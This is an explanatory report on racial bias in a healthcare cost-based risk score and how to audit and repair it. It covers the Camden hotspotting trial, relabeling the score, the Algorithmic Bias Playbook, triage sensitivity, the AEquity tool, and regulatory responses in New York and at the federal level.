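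In *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the Coalition's program or to usual care. All had been hospitalized at least once in the previous six months and had at least two chronic conditions, along with problems such as homelessness, drug use or little social support. After discharge, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients in the program at home an average of 7.6 times, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

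Within 180 days, 62.3 percent of the program group and 61.7 percent of the control group were back in the hospital. The 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from a decrease of 6.0 percentage points to an increase of 7.6. The program also had no measurable effect on days in the hospital, hospital charges or deaths. The program group's chance of an admission fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrollment and the six months after, but the control group's fell by a similar amount, because patients chosen at an unusually bad time tend to get closer to their average afterward.

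The trial has limits as evidence about risk scores. The Coalition chose patients by their recent hospital stays and personal circumstances, whereas a score that predicts next year's cost can account for some of the expected improvement. The Coalition planned a home visit within five days and a medical appointment within seven, but only 28 percent of patients got both on time. The trial was also too small to detect modest effects or differences between groups of patients. But it does show that great need does not guarantee benefit. Finkelstein and colleagues note that in earlier randomized trials, similar programs for patients with less complex problems reduced readmissions by 15 to 45 percent, which suggests that the most complex patients may benefit less.

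A later analysis found signs that the program helped some of the Camden patients. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), whose team included Coalition staff, reported it in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*. They used information from before the random assignment to predict who would take an active part in the program, then compared the program and control groups among the 20 percent most likely to do so (156 patients). In the program group, 19.0 percent were back in the hospital within 30 days, against 31.2 percent of the control group. At 180 days the figures were 53.2 and 66.2 percent, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers tested many outcomes and subsets after the main result was known, so the finding needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

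These patients had more lung and kidney disease than the full sample but fewer recent hospital stays (2.0 in six months, compared with 2.7). This gives some support to using a label based on illness rather than hospital use. They were also less likely to be Black (44.9 percent, compared with 54.6 percent), so a hospital that chose patients by likely engagement could create a new racial gap.

Choosing patients by expected benefit has worked better in blood pressure treatment, where there is more data. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management*, used data from two trials that had randomly assigned 10,672 people to a standard or a stricter blood pressure target. They estimated each person's gain from the stricter target using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how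 a treatment's effect varies with people's characteristics. According to UCLA, treating the people with the highest estimated benefit gave better results for the population than treating those at highest risk, and many people without high blood pressure stood to gain.

Hospitals can't easily do the same for care management, because random assignment is rare and the trials are small. *Hotspotters Project*, a 2025 protocol for a Dutch trial of a similar kind of care, reports that reliable data on what works for such patients are scarce. The trial plans to include 200 patients, enough to look for an average effect but far too few to estimate each patient's benefit.

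A health label corrects the error of using cost for need, but the hospital still has to rely on the untested assumption that need predicts benefit, and does so equally well for Black and White patients. The 2019 researchers reportedly found no difference by race in their program's effects, but with so few patients enrolled, they could easily have missed a real one.

Even with a perfect measure of benefit, decision-makers would still have to choose what is fair. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 for rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents, with the Black residents living farther away on average. Maximizing court appearances produced 730 extra appearances and gave about 30 percent of the rides to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides produced 710. A hospital faces the same kind of choice if some patients cost more to help than others.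 It has to decide how much total benefit it would give up to reach the people with the greatest need.

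## Repairing the score and auditing others

Obermeyer and colleagues took their completed analysis to the company that makes the score. The company repeated it using its national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

This is the best evidence that the bias extended beyond one hospital, and it came from a company with no interest in finding it. But it covers only commercial insurance, so it doesn't show whether the bias exists among Medicare patients, for whom Milliman found almost no gap with its own score. The 48,772 excess conditions are a total, and the paper's main text does not say how many of the patients were Black. If one in ten were, the excess would average about 0.13 conditions per Black patient across all levels of risk, which isn't comparable with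 the gap of one condition at the hospital's 97th percentile.

### One change to the model

The researchers proposed a repair that left almost everything in place. The model kept its sample, its inputs and its training process, and it still did not use race. Only the label changed, from next year's cost to an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. With the new label, the excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758:

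(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 41,014 / 48,772 ≈ 0.841

The paper rounds this to 84 percent. Chicago Booth's summary gives 86 percent, but that would leave about 6,800 excess conditions, which doesn't match the published count.

Some of this improvement was predictable, because the health part of the index predicts active chronic conditions, which the company also used to measure the bias. Testing for bias in blood pressure or later hospital stays would have been harder to pass. The paper also doesn't report how much weight the index gave to cost or how much accuracy in predicting cost the company gave up, both of which a hospital on a risk-based contract would want to know.

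### Did the repair reach hospitals?

In 2019 the researchers and the company planned to build a predictor of several health measures for a future version of the product. Scientific American reported that the two were working together, and in December Nextgov's *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias* (2019) described the company as working on a fix. There appears to be no public record that a version with the new label went on sale. The Center's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, published in June 2021, describes the relabeling experiment on the hospital's data but no change to the commercial product.

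The company may have made the change without announcing it. A hospital that buys the score would have to ask which variable it predicts, and the people who use a score may not know. In the Playbook's worked example, the head of a population health team says the team's software predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional materials show that it predicts cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped other manufacturers would follow this one's example. At least one competitor, Milliman, later tested its own models for the same bias.

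### When there is no better label

Some organizations have no health measure to train on, or buy a score whose label they can't change. A developer who must keep predicting cost may still be able to improve the score by removing inputs. In the experiment by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, the cost model with fewer inputs identified more high-need patients and more Black patients.

They explain the mechanism with an example from policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person probably committed fewer offenses, because an offense is more likely to lead to an arrest where there are more police. For the same reason, that person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests will therefore use the neighborhood to raise that person's score, although the other person is more likely to offend.

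Something similar can happen with medical bills. Suppose two patients had identical bills last year, but one can easily see a doctor and the other can't. The patient with poor access probably had to be sicker to have the same bill, while the one with easy access will probably cost more next year. An input that indicates access would then improve the prediction of cost and worsen the prediction of need.

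Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give an exact condition. Let *Y* be need, *Y*′ cost, *X* the inputs that the model keeps, and *Z* the inputs in doubt. Adding *Z* changes the mean squared error on need by

*V* − 2*K*

Here *V* is the amount by which *Z* reduces the unexplained variance in cost, E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*)]. *K* is the average covariance, with *X* held fixed, between need and the cost prediction that uses *Z*. Adding *Z* reduces the error on need only if *K* is larger than half of *V*, which can't be negative. If *Z* predicts cost but has no bearing on need once the other inputs are known, *K* is zero and adding *Z* increases the error on need.

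*K* depends on need, which a developer in this position can't observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced the same problem with records of 25,918 felony arrests in one US county. They had data on later arrests but not on later crimes, so they simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighborhood improved the prediction of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. It made the prediction worse if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Without a better label, a developer has to make an assumption of this kind or measure the true outcome for a small sample to check.

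Collecting new data is another option. One of the Center's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to people with poorly controlled diabetes. An algorithm trained on all patients would in effect have treated those without an HbA1c test as healthy. The partner instead trained the algorithm only on patients with a test result, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted values. In early results, the algorithm disproportionately identified patients of color and people in lower-income neighborhoods. This approach assumes that untested patients resemble tested ones with similar records, but results from the kits will show whether they do.

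### The Algorithmic Bias Playbook

The Playbook turns the 2019 study into a four-step procedure for organizations that use algorithms. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues wrote it for executives, technical staff and regulators, and based it on their work with dozens of insurers, hospitals, technology companies and public agencies.

| Step | What the organization does |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every algorithm it uses or is developing, and makes one senior person responsible for the list |
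| Screen | Compares each algorithm's ideal target with its actual target, then tests those most likely to be biased |
| Retrain or discard | Tries a label closer to the ideal target, then new data, and stops using the algorithm if neither works |
| Prevent | Sets up documentation, regular audits and a safe way for staff to report concerns |

The inventory can be difficult because staff often don't think of their tools as algorithms. The Playbook counts any quantitative information as an algorithm if it is given to a decision-maker to inform a decision, and this includes simple point scores. It suggests searching medical record databases for variable names containing words such as "score", "risk" or "index".

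Screening starts with a table that lists each algorithm's ideal and actual targets. For example, a clinic may use an algorithm to predict missed appointments. Ideally it would predict which patients will choose not to come, but it learns from all missed appointments, including those of patients who had no transport. The Playbook's table lists six algorithms, all rated as having a high risk of bias, so it illustrates the problem well but gives little idea of what a low-risk algorithm would look like.

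An organization also has to know each patient's group. If it has no data on race, the Playbook suggests estimating race from surnames and addresses. Such estimates work better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals.

### The diagnostic graph

The main test is a graph. The horizontal axis shows the algorithm's score, with patients sorted into bins such as percentiles. The vertical axis shows the average of some outcome in each bin, with a separate line for each group.

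The analyst first plots the actual target against the risk score, with the score on the horizontal axis. For the cost score, the lines for Black and White patients nearly coincide. The analyst then replaces cost on the vertical axis with a measure of the ideal target, such as active chronic conditions, and the line for Black patients lies above the line for White patients. The vertical distance between the lines is the difference in average illness at a given score. The horizontal distance is how much higher White patients score than Black patients in bins with the same average illness.

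Because no single health measure is complete, the Playbook recommends redrawing the graph with several, as the 2019 study did.

If the graph is unclear, the Playbook suggests a statistical test at the decision cutoff, such as comparing the average illness of Black and White patients in the top 2 percent of scores. This test can mislead because, if the Black patients in that group have higher scores than the White patients, they will tend to be sicker even if the score is perfectly calibrated for illness. Comparing patients in narrower bins avoids the problem.

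### Emergency triage: when a miss is worse than a false alarm

The graph suits a program with few places, where giving a place to a healthier patient means a sicker one goes without. Emergency triage instead decides whom to see first. Nearly every emergency department in the United States does this with the Emergency Severity Index, a set of rules that combines a nurse's judgment of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will need. An academic medical center suspected that resource use was a poor proxy for urgency, because it also varies with race and insurance, and asked the Center's team to check the index for bias.

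A high triage rating gets the patient a quick first assessment. If the patient turns out not to be in danger, the staff have lost a little time and can move on. If the index misses a patient with a critical condition, that patient waits. So the team looked mainly at sensitivity, the share of patients with critical conditions whom the index catches. Equal sensitivity for two groups means

P[flagged | critical, Black] = P[flagged | critical, White]

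Unlike calibration, this test compares patients who had the same outcome. If 100 Black and 100 White patients arrived with critical conditions, and the index identified 70 of the Black patients and 90 of the White patients, it would fail the test regardless of how it classified everyone else.

To measure the ideal target, emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss. Doctors and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes available in the records. By that measure, the index was much better at detecting critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients, though the Playbook gives no figures for the difference. The Playbook defines bias by whether people with equal scores have equal needs. This case qualifies that definition, because which errors matter most depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

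### Can software find the wrong label?

According to the Playbook, only a person can discover a wrong target. The basic checks it describes, which cannot, are comparing the training data with the patients the algorithm serves and testing how well the algorithm predicts its actual target in each group. AEquity, the tool presented in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, instead compares several possible labels with one another.

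AEquity uses an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct data. The tool trains the autoencoder on growing samples of patients from one group who have a given label, such as "high risk". It uses the rate at which the reconstruction error falls to estimate how much data the model needs to learn that group's patterns. If the estimates for Black and White patients differ a lot, the label probably applies to different kinds of people in each group.

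The developers tried this on health-care cost data from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, using three candidate labels: total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions. When total cost defined the high-risk group, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). The scale is logarithmic with base 2, so one group needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference. With chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, all three labels produced a difference, and the smallest was for chronic conditions.

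So an automated comparison can flag a problem with a label using few records, which weakens the Playbook's claim that only a person can discover it. But AEquity found the better label because someone had put it on the list. It also picks the label that makes the groups most alike, which may not be the one that best fits the purpose. A label such as severe kidney failure might select very similar Black and White patients and still miss most of the people a care program is meant for. A person still has to define the program's purpose, propose labels and judge which one fits it. The developers acknowledge that replacing a distorted label takes expert knowledge and can be slow and expensive. They also tested AEquity here on a case where the answer was already known.

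### Does a better label leave the cause in place?

A new label changes who gets help without changing why equally sick Black patients receive less care. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin raised this objection in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary that *Science* published alongside the study. She argued that Black patients' lower costs reflect how little the health system values them.

Kusner and Loftus (2020) begin *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* with the same risk score and argue that developers should build causal models, which describe how the data arose, including the influence of unrecorded factors such as access to care. When race affects nearly every variable in such a model, they write, an algorithmic solution "would paper over a system that needs fundamental change."

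Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases can be fixed with better labels, without new statistical methods. Companies already spend heavily on creating labels to predict what consumers will do. Making a good label for health takes medical knowledge and repeated trials, but the researchers see no reason it can't be done.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different problems. Relabeling can give program places to sicker patients at the next enrollment, before the health system changes, but it would do little about the $1,801 difference in yearly spending between equally ill Black and white patients. Unequal care also limits the repair, because a score that predicts recorded conditions will still underrate patients whose illnesses go undiagnosed.

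### Regulators and legislators

New York acted first. Its financial services and health departments opened an investigation with a letter to UnitedHealth on October 25, 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The officials wrote that state law forbids insurers from relying on or promoting a discriminatory algorithm. They also considered the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. This matters because label choice bias can arise without intent. Neither department appears to have published an outcome.

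In July 2024 the financial services department issued broader guidance. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that insurers must check that their use of AI and outside data does not discriminate unfairly, look for a less biased alternative if one group fares worse, and take responsibility for tools they buy from others. The guidance concerns underwriting and pricing, so it does not cover a hospital's choice of patients for a care program.

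In December 2019 Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden wrote to health insurers and two federal agencies. They asked the insurers whether they routinely audited their algorithms for bias. They asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main public insurance programs, whether it required hospitals and health plans to submit data on the algorithms they used. Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias* gives December 31 as the deadline. The senators also wanted the Federal Trade Commission to commit to investigating discriminatory algorithms, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office. No replies appear to be public.

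Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2021) announced that, in response to a later request, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had agreed to review clinical algorithms that use race. This is a different problem from the one with the cost score, which does not use race.

The same distinction affects the main federal rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a final rule applying the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals, insurers and other organizations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to find any tools they use that take race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. An organization that looked only for tools with race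 as an input would miss the cost score. The search requirement would still cover the score because it uses age and sex, but those inputs are unrelated to the bias the study found. The general ban would also apply to racial discrimination through the score, though someone would have to test for it first.

The Playbook cites a closer legal parallel in employment law. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that had set a minimum height and weight for guards as a proxy for strength. The requirement excluded many women, and the prison system could have tested strength directly.

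KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a June podcast episode with Obermeyer, was about how far the industry has changed since 2019. Federal oversight has been getting weaker. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, published in November, Runquist (2026) describes federal requirements as being narrowed, but this description is too general to show whether the Section 1557 duties have changed. Runquist argues that health-system leaders have the most direct influence because they decide which tools to buy, and offers them a checklist for auditing a product before purchase and model clauses for vendor contracts.
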